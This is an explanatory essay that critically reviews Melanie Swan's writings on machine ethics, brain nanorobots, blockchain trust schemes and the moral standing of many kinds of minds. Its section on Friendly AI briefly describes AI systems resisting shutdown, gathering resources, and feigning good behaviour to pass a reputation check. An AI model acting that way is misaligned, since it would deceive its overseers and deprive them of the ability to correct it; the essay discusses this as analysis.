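# Melanie Swan on machine ethics, human enhancement and posthuman intelligence

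## Who Melanie Swan is and where these writings appeared

Melanie Swan is a futurist and philosopher whose essays and papers from 2014 to 2016 deal with the ethics of altered human minds and artificial minds. She wrote several of them as an Affiliate Scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small American think tank. Machine ethics usually means trying to build moral behaviour into machines. Swan wanted it to also cover people with machines in their brains and any values that machines develop themselves. She expected many kinds of minds to coexist in the future and proposed that blockchains, the shared ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin, could let them deal with one another safely.

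The background to these writings is transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present human limits of body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) recounts how a movement formed around it in California in the 1980s. Some of its members want to improve the living body, while others look forward to minds that run on computers. Swan wrote about both, often in the same piece.

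### Finance, genomics, philosophy

Swan trained in finance. A profile on the website Edge, *Melanie Swan*, lists an MBA from the Wharton School, jobs at J.P. Morgan, Fidelity and Arthur Andersen, and a period as director of research at a telecoms consultancy. CoinDesk's *Think Tank* (2014), a news report on one of her IEET articles, adds that she traded options. Her later essays reflect this training in treating even the relations between humans and machines as transactions that somebody has to check and settle.

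She then turned to health data and founded DIYgenomics, a group whose members organise their own health studies. Her 2012 survey, *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies*, lists it among the three largest such communities, along with the self-trackers of the Quantified Self movement. The survey covers group studies of mental performance, vitamin deficiency and ageing, whose organisers published more often without peer review than with it. In *Health 2050*, Swan (2012) set out a plan for personalised preventive medicine to replace a system concerned only with curing disease.

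She drew directly on this work in her writing on the mind. In *Ethics of Perception and Nanocognition*, Swan (2014) predicted that people would come to share data about their mental health, and later even about their desires. Her evidence was that people who made their own genomic results public had helped to destigmatize disease. This is weak support for such a large forecast, because people who volunteer their genomes mostly expect no harm from it, and she gave no figures on anyone else.

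She later earned a master's degree in philosophy from Kingston University London and Université Paris 8. She draws most on the French writers Henri Bergson, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. A 2014 conference biography from the ASU College of Law lists her interests as cognitive enhancement, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, anti-ageing technologies and big data. It does not mention blockchains, but by November of that year she was writing about them for IEET. She founded an Institute for Blockchain Studies and published a book about blockchains in 2015. A later profile, the International Institute of Communications' *Melanie Swan*, places her in the philosophy department at Purdue University.

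### IEET and the technoprogressives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded IEET in 2004. CoinDesk reported that it began as an offshoot of Humanity+, the transhumanist association that Bostrom had co-founded in 1998 under another name.

IEET calls its position technoprogressive, meaning that it supports human enhancement but wants democratic and accountable authorities to regulate it so that the costs, risks and benefits are shared fairly among everyone concerned. Libertarian transhumanists want the state not to interfere. Farman describes their outlook as a mix of free-market ideology and hostility to government that is dominant in Silicon Valley, and he names Hughes as a leading technoprogressive. For example, a libertarian would let any company sell a memory-enhancing implant to any adult who can pay, while a technoprogressive would have a public agency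 test it first and then ask how poorer people could get it.

An IEET affiliation alone does not place a writer in either camp, since the institute says that only some of its fellows hold transhumanist views. Swan's paper on perception has some technoprogressive elements. Its first conditions for brain nanorobots include compliance with agreed industry norms and access across the digital divide. She never reconciled this with her blockchain writing, in which she hoped that code working without a trusted authority would produce fair dealing, and said little about parliaments or regulators.

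### The texts

IEET carried at least four of Swan's essays between November 2014 and January 2015. Other texts from these years appeared on her own blog, on Edge, or in magazines and journals, and she sometimes published the same text in two places. In order of date, the main ones are these:

- May 2014: on her blog Swan posted *Futurist Ethics of Immanence* (2014), a sketch of an ethics that begins from a person's own desires and experience and not from rules set in advance.
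- 2014: the *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, a publication of the Terasem Movement, carried the perception paper, in which Swan asks what moral principles should guide nanorobots that help a brain to perceive and remember.
- August 2014: the blog post *Machine Ethics Interfaces* (2014) distinguishes three senses of "machine ethics". Swan also worked the theme up into a chapter for an academic book.
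- November 2014: an IEET article presented the blockchain as the economic layer that the web had lacked. This is the piece that CoinDesk reported on 11 November.
- 17 November 2014: IEET published her essay on how a blockchain might carry out transactions only for well-behaved AIs.
- 8 December 2014: a further IEET essay returned to brain nanorobots and to what Bergson and Deleuze wrote about perception.
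- 27 January 2015: Swan (2015), in *Blockchain Consensus Models Increase the Information Resolution of the Universe*, asked what kind of information a blockchain produces. The IEET page also bears the name of her blog, "Broader Perspective".
- 2015: Edge puts one question a year to scientists and writers, and that year asked what they thought about machines that think. Swan (2015), in *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence*, answered with a picture of many kinds of minds. In reply to another of the annual questions Swan, in *Rethinking Authority With The Blockchain Crypto Enlightenment*, asked whether people would find their relation to technology empowering or enslaving.
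- December 2015: *Blockchain Thinking* (2017) describes a mind built as a blockchain process. The free online version dates from 29 June 2017, but the article first came out in print a year and a half earlier, in volume 34, number 4 of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015).
- 2016: a paper on "cloudminds", several minds linked over the internet to pursue a common goal, appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which IEET publishes.

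Few of these texts are research papers in the ordinary sense. They contain definitions, proposals and forecasts, but none reports an experiment, and the forecasts are heavily qualified with "could" and "might". The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* is peer-reviewed, though it deliberately published work that other journals found too speculative. *Blockchain Thinking* ran as an opinion piece, and Swan warned in it that the proposal was highly speculative and that she had not considered whether anyone could build it soon.

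### How a blockchain works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of. Swan (2017), in *Anticipating the Economic Benefits of Blockchain*, defines it as software for moving money, assets and information over the internet without a third party such as a bank. The computers add new entries at the end and don't change the old ones. The hard part is agreeing on the next entry when nobody is in charge. A hypothetical Bitcoin payment shows how the computers do this.

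Ana has 5 coins and wants to pay Ben 2 of them for a bicycle. Her wallet program writes a message that points to the earlier entry in which she received the 5 coins. The message assigns 2 to Ben and returns 3 to her, minus a small fee. The program signs the message with her private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private key. The program then sends the message to the network, where each computer checks that the signature is valid and that no earlier entry has spent those coins, then passes the message on.

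The signature alone would not protect Ben, because Ana could sign a second message that sends the same coins to Carl, and both signatures would be genuine. The computers have to settle which payment counts, and they do this through a procedure called the consensus mechanism.

In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add entries to a shared ledger. A miner gathers waiting payments into a block and includes a hash of the previous block. A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from any piece of data, and it changes completely if a single character of the data changes. The miner then tries different numbers in the block until the block's hash falls below a set target. Miners can only find such a number by trial and error, which uses electricity. About every ten minutes, a miner succeeds and sends its block to the other computers, which can check the result with very little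 work. They also recheck the payments, add the block to their copies of the ledger and start on the next one. The successful miner collects new coins and fees.

If the block contains Ana's payment to Ben, that payment now has one confirmation, and the computers will reject the one to Carl because Ana has already spent those coins. Every later block adds a confirmation. To reverse the payment, an attacker would have to redo the work from that block onward and overtake all the other miners. If the attacker controls a share q of the computing power, less than half, and is z blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (q/(1 − q))^z. For an attacker with a tenth of the power who is six blocks behind, the chance is one in 531,441. An attacker with half the power or more will eventually catch up.

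A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. Ana could lock her 2 coins into one that pays Ben if a courier's signed notice of delivery arrives by Friday, and otherwise returns the coins to her. Once it is running, neither of them can stop it. Swan notes in the Edge essay that nobody can breach such a contract, but that it will also execute "even if later conditions have changed". The program cannot check for itself whether the bicycle arrived, so it depends on the courier's notice. Programmers call this kind of outside source an oracle. When smart contracts run a whole organisation, Swan calls it a decentralised autonomous corporation, or DAC. Much of this was still only planned when she began writing about it. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, opened in July 2015, after all four of the IEET essays in the list had appeared.

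### Information by consensus

Dependence on outside reports is a problem for the IEET essay of January 2015. In it, Swan sorts information into three levels. The lowest is raw data, the next is data that social peers have recommended, and the highest is data that a blockchain has validated. She writes that a group of "intelligent agent experts" confirms the "quality, accuracy, and truth value" of data at the highest level, and she compares this to the vote of a populace.

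Bitcoin's miners do much less than that. They establish that Ana signed her message, that she had the coins, and the order of the payments. If Ben had stolen the bicycle and entered himself in a blockchain register as its owner, the computers would preserve the false entry just as they would a true one. The comparison with a popular vote also fails, because influence over the ledger depends on computing power, so a single firm with enough machines can outweigh many people with laptops.

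Swan could reply that she had later systems in mind, since she calls mining only the "current incarnation" of the idea. In a later system, a panel of qualified agents might vote on the content of each entry. But then any reliability in the data would come from the panel, and the blockchain would add a record of the vote that is very hard to alter. Swan's IEET essay of November 2014 has the same three levels, but it calls the third "consensus-recommended". By January she had changed this to the stronger "consensus-validated". The earlier term fits the mechanism better, though even that overstates what the mechanism does.

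Swan labels the last step of the January essay speculative. She suggests that the universe is information, that progress means moving to higher-resolution information, and that blockchains might eventually raise the resolution of the universe itself. A reader asked in a comment whether she meant people's observations or the fabric of the cosmos, and Swan doesn't specify which in the essay. The idea is less eccentric among transhumanists than it sounds. According to Farman, the belief that the mind, like everything else, comes down to information is at the core of the movement.

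### Friendly AI and superintelligence

These texts also use two terms from a debate that was active in 2014 and 2015. One, "Friendly AI," meant an AI that reliably benefits humans, roughly what researchers now call aligned AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the term into use in the early 2000s, using "friendly" to describe the system's ultimate goals rather than its manner.

"Superintelligence" meant an intellect far better than any human at practically every mental task. Bostrom, IEET's co-founder, popularized the word with his 2014 book of that title. He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. On that view, its makers have to get the goals right before it becomes superintelligent, because they may be unable to correct it afterwards.

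Swan used the vocabulary more loosely. In her November 2014 essay for IEET, she described a "technological singularity" as the moment when machine intelligence supersedes human intelligence, and friendly AIs as "cooperative, moral players within a society". Under the mechanism she proposed there, an AI's transactions go through if it has a good reputation, which depends only on its conduct. An AI with harmful goals could pass that test as long as behaving well was to its advantage, and neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom would have called such an AI friendly.

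## Machine ethics and the ethics of enhanced perception

In her blog post of August 2014, Swan gave the term "machine ethics" three senses:

- In the conventional sense, designers try to build human morality into robots, self-driving cars and AI programs so that these don't harm people, whether on purpose or by accident.
- In a broader sense, it covers any question that joins machines and ethics. Swan includes the idea, which she links to the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, that classes of machines might evolve values of their own. People could work out those values by watching what the machines do.
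- The term can also mean new ethical ideas that arise among humans with machines in their brains.

Swan objects to the conventional sense. She sees no reason to assume that human ethics suits machines, except in their dealings with humans.

That exception removes most of the objection. In *Moral Machines*, the book Swan cites for the conventional view, the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue that because machines increasingly make decisions affecting people without a human checking each one, designers should make them sensitive to the moral features of a situation. This argument is about machines' dealings with humans, which Swan already leaves to human ethics. Her objection can apply only to dealings among machines, and many of these affect people too. If two landlords' pricing programs learn to stop undercutting each other, tenants pay more even though no human takes part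 in the exchange.

Swan has a better case if machines can be harmed. A mind that could restore itself from a backup might lose little if someone deleted one copy, so the human rule against killing might not fit it, though she doesn't say what rule would.

Watching how machines behave would not show whether their values are good. Suppose warehouse robots learn to give way to whichever robot carries the heavier load. An observer can record that custom but needs some other standard to judge it. The philosopher Vincent Müller, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that there is one consistent notion of machine ethics. Under weak versions, "ethics" includes things that would not normally count as ethics, while strong versions may describe machines that do not yet exist. Swan's idea of evolved values could be weak or strong, depending on whether the machines merely have habits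 or can reflect on them.

In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged the conventional project on different grounds, arguing that the usual reasons for building moral reasoning into machines are weak because a machine in a morally serious setting may need only to be safe. On this view, a robotic mower can stop for a child using a good sensor, without any moral reasoning. Their argument challenges Wallach and Allen more strongly than Swan's does, and it barely affects her own practical proposal.

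### A home robot with ethical settings

Swan proposes a machine ethics interface, a software module through which a machine and its user deal with ethical matters. It might warn the user about an ethical problem or include a fixed protection such as a kill switch. It might also let users choose ethical settings from a menu, much as they now choose a font or screen brightness.

For example, an 82-year-old man has a home robot that carries his laundry and watches for falls. He turns off its camera in the bathroom and bedroom, has it erase sound recordings after a day, and lets it send his daughter fall alerts but no video. One morning he has been in the bathroom for an hour. The robot leaves the camera off, asks through the door whether he is all right, and phones his daughter if he doesn't answer within two minutes. A red button on its back cuts power to the motors.

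None of this requires the robot to reason about right and wrong. The philosopher James Moor would call it an implicit ethical agent, a machine with safe behaviour built into its design. But the comparison with screen brightness is limited, because the robot's settings affect other people. A visitor hasn't agreed to the recordings, and the daughter may want video. Somebody also has to keep certain options out of the settings, because a kill switch doesn't protect people if anyone can disable it there. A relative with the password could also turn the bedroom camera back on. Similarly, the roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield found, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a robot programmed to follow ethical rules can very easily be changed to follow unethical ones.

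In her slides for a conference talk, *Ethics of Perception in Nanocognition (Nanorobot-aided Cognition)*, Swan (2013) adds that such interfaces already exist by default. She is right, because a camera that uploads video unless its owner objects already has an ethical setting chosen by its manufacturer.

### Nanorobots in the brain

Swan's most ambitious use for these interfaces is in the brain. In her 2014 paper on brain nanorobots, she begins with medical particles that already carry drugs to chosen cells, then moves on to hypothetical devices such as artificial red blood cells. Cognitive nanorobots would be neural prosthetics on the same scale. Swan treats cognition as, in some sense, just another biological function to manage and improve.

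Swan places the drug particle and the thinking aid on one continuum, but the gap between them is large. A particle only has to release its drug in the right place, whereas a cognitive nanorobot would have to recognise what a group of neurons was doing and change it usefully, without damaging the cells or provoking the immune system. Bostrom (2006), in *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*, wrote that nanotechnology had not yet been applied to cognitive enhancement, and Swan gives no example from the eight years between that paper and hers. She did stay with the subject, and *Publications of Robert A. Freitas Jr* lists her as one of twelve authors on a 2019 paper about connecting human brains to the cloud.

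Swan distinguishes two levels of concern about the nanorobots. The first applies to any nanotechnology and includes safe manufacture and disposal, authentication, and protection against viruses. The second arises because these devices work in a mind. They might impair a person's thinking or edit the person's values, for instance by making them care less about the environment. Virus protection would not catch such an edit if the nanorobots were working as their maker intended.

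### Bergson on perception and memory

Swan draws on Henri Bergson (1859–1941) to explain what the nanorobots would act on. Bergson held that experience has a measurable side and a felt side. A clock can measure a ten-minute wait for a train, but the wait also has a felt length, which he called duration. He thought people act freely when their actions flow from this inner experience. In his view, each such state of mind occurs only once, so no law can connect it to the act that follows.

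In Bergson's theory of perception, images belong to the objects outside, and the body selects the ones that matter for action. Most people suppose instead that the brain makes pictures of the world and stores them. Bergson drew memory as a cone standing on its point. The wide end is "pure memory", the whole of a person's past, and the point touches the present moment. When something happens in the present, part of the past moves down the cone and becomes an image that the person can use. For example, a man might smell floor polish, think vaguely of school, and then see one particular corridor and remember the teacher who shouted at him there. Swan compares this process to focusing a camera. She concludes that people should ask how a memory comes back rather than where it is stored.

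Modern research supports the idea that remembering rebuilds the past each time, but not the claim that memory has no place in the brain. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT marked the cells in the mouse hippocampus that were active while the animals learned to fear a chamber. When the researchers later put the mice in a different chamber and shone light on those cells, the mice froze. A device in the brain can act on a memory only if the memory has a physical basis like this. If Bergson were right about pure memory, nanorobots could still help or block recall, but they could never reach the memory itself.

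Bergson's account of freedom raises a further difficulty. Swan hopes that technology will help people act freely more often, but a device works by rules, and for Bergson free acts are those that no rule can predict. She could answer that the nanorobots would only turn a person's attention inward and not affect the choice of action. That would be consistent with Bergson, but it is a much smaller role than editing values.

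### From "Ethics 1.0" to "Ethics 2.0"

Swan sorts Western ethics into three models. Act-based models, such as those of Kant and the utilitarians, evaluate what a person does. Agent-based models focus on character. Situational models are based on the view that circumstances determine behaviour, and in *Futurist Ethics of Immanence* she writes that experiments have validated this view. She calls all three "Ethics 1.0" because they measure people against an external ideal, and people can at best return to that baseline.

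This history mixes claims about how people behave with claims about how they should behave. John Darley and Daniel Batson found in 1973 that theology students in a great hurry mostly walked past a man slumped in a doorway. The experiment helps to explain why people fail to help, but it doesn't establish whether the students should have stopped. The baseline is also wrong for some of the theories on Swan's list. A utilitarian can nearly always do more good, and Aristotle's ethics of character is about living well, which is close to what Swan herself wants.

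"Ethics 2.0" is Swan's ethics of immanence, which aims to enlarge a life instead of judging it. A person starts from their own desires and expands what they can perceive and do. Swan takes from Deleuze and Guattari the idea that desire produces things and is more than a lack. Ethics between people would then become a more honest negotiation between their desires, with less repression.

Negotiation works badly when one side is much stronger. If an employer wants staff to answer messages at midnight and the staff want to sleep, both can state their desires honestly and the employer will still usually win. Calling that result unfair requires a standard that doesn't come from either side's desires. Swan partly concedes this at the end of her paper, where she suggests that the nanorobots might start from a version of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. These fictional laws forbid a robot to harm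 a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and require it to obey humans unless that would cause harm. Asimov's stories show how such laws can conflict. If a user orders her nanorobots to block the memory of a violent former partner, obeying would relieve her pain but might expose her to him again.

### What the nanorobots would do

Swan lists uses for cognitive nanorobots in the 2014 paper and in an earlier blog post, *Killer Apps of Cognitive Nanorobotics* (2013). The most obvious to her is reducing biases such as overconfidence and loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The nanorobots would also manage memory, bringing up the right memory when the user needs it, perhaps with added data from the internet, and blocking others, for example after a trauma. They would draw out and optimise a person's values and desires. They might also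 enrich perception by letting someone see several realities at once or "think in time instead of space". In the blog post she adds apps for seeing another person's point of view, with that person's permission, so that two people in a dispute could look for common ground.

Bias reduction fits poorly with an ethics that rejects outside standards. A weather forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of rain but right only 60 per cent of the time is overconfident, as weather records can show. Loss aversion is harder to classify. Someone who refuses an even bet of 100 euros may be making a mistake, or may care more about keeping what they have. Somebody would have to decide whether this was a bias or a value before the nanorobots could correct it.

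Swan also asks what should count as reality once people can choose how they perceive it. She calls it "imaginable" that a transhumanist could argue that experiencing raw reality is unethical because it is inhumane, unproductive or harmful. She doesn't adopt this view, which appears in the slides only as a question. Elsewhere she imagines nearly the opposite, an ethics in which access to objective reality is a basic right.

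### Who sets the parameters

Swan expects users to choose their own settings, but the manufacturer would still decide which options to offer and set the defaults. She proposes no safeguard against this. She repeats Foucault's advice to notice small relations of power in every interaction, and Deleuze and Guattari's warning against recreating old power structures in new transhuman spaces. These ideas could support a safeguard, but she doesn't apply them to the company that makes the nanorobots.

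Employers could also add pressure. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, mention the suggestion that many people would rather fly with airlines whose staff take drugs to stay alert. Staff who refuse the drugs could then lose their jobs because of competition. An employer might ask for a setting on Swan's devices that makes overtime feel worthwhile.

Consent is a problem even without pressure. Suppose a lawyer, Noor, works seventy hours a week and wishes she cared more about her family. She sets her nanorobots to make her value time at home more, and a year later she is glad she did. Her gladness is poor evidence that she chose well, because it comes from the values the nanorobots gave her. If a fault had made her care only about fees, she might be just as glad. Her consent beforehand is better evidence, but she based it on values she was about to change.

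Something like this has already happened by accident. In 2004 the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease whose implanted brain stimulator relieved his symptoms but made him manic. With the stimulator off, he was bedridden but mentally competent, so his doctors asked him then what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They could ask him because the effect was reversible. A value-editing device would at least need to be reversible too, perhaps with settings that lapse after a few months, so that Noor could decide again with her old values and a memory of the new ones.

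Swan doesn't discuss consent of this kind, but her texts contain two possible replies. One is that, as Swan points out, evolution and society have already biased human perception, so a person who refuses the device also keeps values they never chose. This is true, but evolution, unlike the device, has no owner who could change a million people's values overnight with a software update.

The other reply is that the nanorobots would "elicit" desires, which suggests bringing out what is already there. If Noor had always cared most about her family and had lost sight of it, the device would be restoring her own values. But Swan also looks forward to people editing their desires, which is the same operation as the editing of values that was one of the dangers she began with. Only the user's approval could distinguish the recommended use from the dangerous one, and the device can alter that approval.

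### Capacities or experience

Bostrom and Sandberg also defend enhancement, but they base their case on what it lets people do. They define cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending core capacities of the mind, such as attention and memory, by improving its internal or external tools, so education and coffee count as well as drugs and implants. They cite an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1 per cent for men and 3.6 per cent for women, and argue that cleverer people would also help to solve shared problems. As a rule of thumb, they say, most existing biomedical techniques improve test performance by at most 10 to 20 per cent.

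An advantage of this approach is that researchers can check its results. They can give one group a memory drug and another a placebo, then count the words each group recalls. Swan wants richer inner experience, which on Bergson's account nobody can measure. The only evidence that her nanorobots worked would be the user's own report, and the nanorobots might have influenced that report.

Swan's approach does address complaints such as the feeling that life is passing unnoticed, which Bostrom and Sandberg leave out. A better memory may do little for someone who feels this way, and Bostrom and Sandberg themselves note that studies find no link between higher intelligence and greater happiness.

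Bostrom and Sandberg would let users decide whether to accept the risks of enhancement, with medical advice, as patients do with cosmetic surgery. They also consider enhancement licences for people who can show that they understand a risky procedure and can handle it responsibly. Both ideas suit a memory drug, because the user can compare its effects with goals that stay much the same. They work less well for Noor, because she could pass any test on the risks and still have no fixed goals against which to judge the result.

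### Neural implants in 2026

Bostrom predicted in 2006 that neural implants would not become common enhancements until someone found a "killer application" that technology outside the body could not match. Healthy people can already control computers with their eyes, fingers and voices. Swan used the same phrase for her list of applications, but a phone could do much of what she describes, such as warning users of overconfidence or finding a forgotten name. The uses that most clearly need a brain implant directly change felt experience or desire, and they are also the hardest to consent to.

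In 2026 implants are still mainly medical devices built from electrodes and chips, and nobody has a working cognitive nanorobot. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that some implants can translate brain signals into intended movement, facial gestures, emotions or speech. AI is speeding up this decoding. The website CAFE reported in 2025 that the implant company Synchron was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on Chiral, a large AI model trained on brain data. Swan's proposal goes far beyond reading signals, because it would also require writing new perceptions and values into the brain.

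The law has first addressed the reading of brain data. Swan's slides already had a page on "neural data privacy rights", which treated brain data as a matter of ownership, access and permission, like genomic or financial records. American law often takes a similar approach, and Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) describes growing doubt about whether notice and consent are enough for data that may reveal what a person thinks or feels. CAFE notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can clear an implant as safe and effective but has no authority over what happens to the data afterwards.

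Fewer rules deal with changes to the mind itself. Spichak (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and other experts want a right to mental identity, which would protect people from technology that alters the self. Forbidding every such change would rule out Swan's value settings. If the right allowed changes the user had agreed to, regulators would have to decide whether to ask Noor before or after the change.

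## Many kinds of minds, uploaded minds and linked minds

In her 2015 essay for Edge, Swan also wants to enlarge what a being can do, but she extends this aim from people with devices in their brains to every kind of mind. She lists unenhanced humans, humans enhanced by drugs, wearable devices or brain-computer interfaces, software simulations of the neocortex, uploaded minds, and corporations. She also includes many forms of AI, such as neural networks, organisations run by smart contracts and "empathic compassionate machines". Swan calls a world that contains them all multi-species intelligence.

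Swan uses "species" loosely, since one person could belong to several of the kinds on her list over a lifetime, starting unenhanced, getting an implant at forty and uploading at eighty. The list also mixes things that already existed in 2015, such as corporations and neural networks, with things that nobody has built yet, and she doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

Swan writes that machines' origins will "necessarily" differ from those of humans. Evolution gave humans bodies, emotions that serve as quick guides in danger, and drives to gain resources, status, mates and acceptance by a group. Machines will lack this legacy, "at least in the same way", so their thinking, values and cultures could be quite different.

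That qualification has turned out to be important, because the leading AI systems of 2026 run on language models. These models learn by predicting text that humans wrote, much of it about status, rivalry and courtship. They can write a convincing letter from a jealous husband even though they never competed for a mate. A machine might also seek resources for the reason Bostrom gave, whatever its goals. So a machine that didn't evolve could still have motives like those that evolution produced.

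Swan finds two differences already present, one in law and one in personal identity. People who sign an ordinary contract can choose how strictly to enforce it, so a landlord can let a tenant who has been in hospital pay late. A smart contract that controls the front door locks out a tenant who hasn't paid by the due date, unless its programmer made an exception for hospital stays. The difference in personal identity is that humans forget, which lets them forgive one another and start again, while machine memory is perfect and can bring back the smallest detail at any time. Swan thinks machine memory becomes oppressive only when people feed it back into rigid human institutions, and that it could help people observe themselves.

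Machine memory is less perfect than Swan suggests. Disks fail, and the neural networks on her list mostly keep statistical traces of their training data, not exact copies. People also often choose how long to keep a record. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can require a search engine to remove some links to old information about them. A society could similarly require machines to delete some memories, but deletion would be hard on a blockchain, the tool Swan prefers.

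### Growth as a common measure

Swan looks for something all these minds share. She objects to calling relations between humans and machines friendly or unfriendly, and would instead treat all entities equally and place them on one spectrum by their capacity for individuation, meaning their ability to grow and realise their potential.

The term "individuation" comes from Simondon. *Gilbert Simondon*, Wark and Sutherland's introduction to a 2015 journal issue that includes an article by Swan, explains that he used it for the process by which an individual comes into being. He used a different word, "concretization", for the development of technical objects. Swan therefore can't rely on Simondon when she puts humans and machines on the same spectrum, which is the step her equality claim most needs. She also changes individuation from a process into a capacity that a being can have more or less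 of.

Growth is a poor test of who deserves moral concern. Swan's list includes corporations, and a supermarket chain can grow from ten shops to a thousand, but customers do not wrong it by shopping elsewhere. A woman with advanced dementia may have little growth ahead of her, yet a nurse who handles her roughly wrongs her because the handling causes her pain.

Her case points to sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) starts by assuming that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral patienthood, the status of a being that others must consider for its own sake. This standard would include the woman and exclude the supermarket chain, but it would leave much of Swan's list in doubt, because researchers disagree about whether a machine can be conscious and how to test for it.

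Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, offer Swan better support. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's account, in which a person has the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, roughly the abilities to cooperate on fair terms and to form and pursue aims. They argue that neither requires sentience, so a machine without feelings could in principle be a person. Forming and revising one's aims is close to what Swan means by individuation. But her scheme includes nothing like a sense of justice, and a mind that grew well without one could endanger the others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that current AI systems have these abilities, or that future ones will acquire them unless their makers design for them.

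They also find identical treatment hard to justify, because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same person over time and in what they need to go on existing. For example, if an uploaded woman made a thousand copies of herself the night before an election, one vote per mind would let her outvote a village, while a single shared vote would leave most of those minds without a say. Equal standing would need different rules for different kinds of mind, and Swan doesn't propose any.

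Placing beings on a spectrum of capacity also risks ranking them. If a hospital generator could power either a 90-year-old's ventilator or an AI that learns a new language every day, a rule based on capacity for growth would give the electricity to the AI. Rawls avoided this kind of result by setting a threshold. On his view, everyone who has the two abilities to a minimum degree has a claim to equal justice, and exceeding that minimum doesn't strengthen the claim.

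Swan sets no threshold. She might reply that her spectrum only describes minds and that a high position on it doesn't entitle a mind to anything, but then the spectrum can't explain why minds deserve equal treatment. In the version she posted on her blog, Futurememes, in January 2015, she drops the call to treat all entities equally and asks only that they share common ground and values on matters such as growth. Even this fits badly with her account of machine thinking, since a mind without inherited drives might not want to grow.

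### Unequal neighbours

A writer on the blog Afflictor was sceptical of the Edge essay, arguing that if superintelligent people lived beside much less intelligent ones, the result would probably be far worse than today's inequality of wealth. Homo sapiens once shared the world with other human species and outlasted them all, perhaps without meaning to. The writer thought that a large gap in intelligence between groups of humans, or between humans and sentient machines, might end similarly, and doubted that Swan's trust-building models would prevent it.

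Neanderthals are weak evidence for this. Researchers still dispute why they died out, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so the two groups mixed as well as competed. Orangutans are a clearer example. Companies that clear forest for palm oil usually have nothing against orangutans, but the orangutans lose their homes anyway. Swan's blockchain safeguards apply to transactions, so they would not protect orangutans, which take no part in the sale of the land. A weaker mind could be harmed in the same way even if every stronger mind kept its contracts. A shared aim of growth may add to the danger, because growth takes land, energy and computers.

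### Relationships and responsibility

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) try to assess moral standing without requiring proof of sentience. People infer an animal's feelings from shared ancestry and similar nerves, but neither helps with software. Pasandi and Pasandi therefore focus on the relationship between a person and a machine, and propose a four-tier assessment in which moral standing comes in degrees. One of their cases is Replika, an app that offers artificial companions. They cite a Harvard Business School study that found users' mental health got measurably worse after the company changed the companions' personalities.

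That finding is good evidence that a company can owe something to its users, whether or not the companion has any standing of its own. Relationships are also an unreliable guide to who matters. A popular chatbot may have millions of admirers while an uploaded man running alone on a forgotten server has none, yet he seems more likely to be a victim. Swan's view handles his case better, because his ability to grow doesn't depend on anyone knowing him. Pasandi and Pasandi also assess capabilities, which might give him standing, but that standing wouldn't come from a relationship.

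Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, rejected the idea of artificial persons. He was addressing a meeting on 30 October. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He said that machines are tools that feel neither joy nor pain and do not mature through relationships. He thus denied them the growth that Swan offers as common ground. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving injured people to confront "a faceless entity".

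The Pope's warning about responsibility matters even to someone who is unsure what machines feel. A DAC, one of the minds on Swan's list, might own a driverless taxi that hits a cyclist. If the DAC is the only legal person involved, the cyclist can claim only what is in its wallet, and the people who wrote the code and took the profits can avoid liability. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with ordinary cars. But the warning is mainly an argument against making machines answerable in place of humans, and a much weaker one against protecting them. Cruelty laws protect dogs without making dogs liable for anything. A similar law could forbid a server company to torment an uploaded mind and hold the company's directors responsible.

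### Mindfiles and the brain as a company

In Swan's account, an uploaded mind begins as a mindfile, a digital record meant to capture a person's memories and ways of thinking. In *Blockchain Thinking* she describes how somebody would assemble a "digital you", either through existing services or, later, with software that builds it from the person's online traces. The file would then act under guidance at first and more independently over time. It might earn money online, handle paperwork, and have experiences that it then synchronises with the original person. AI agents can already do the paperwork, but copying someone's writing style doesn't make a program that person.

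A "personal thinking chain" would supply richer material by logging a person's thoughts and feelings through wearable sensors, brain implants and perhaps nanorobots. The files would be kept in secure storage outside the blockchain, which would hold pointers to them and a record of who owns them and who may open them. Swan imagines people using the log to restore memories after a stroke, or leaving it to their heirs.

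She also suggests that hashes could confirm that an upload captured everything in the brain. A Merkle tree, in which a program hashes pieces of data and then hashes the hashes, would reduce a whole brain state to one number. This method can check one digital copy against another, but not against a living brain, because the brain has no file to hash. Two scans taken a second apart would differ somewhere and so give completely different numbers.

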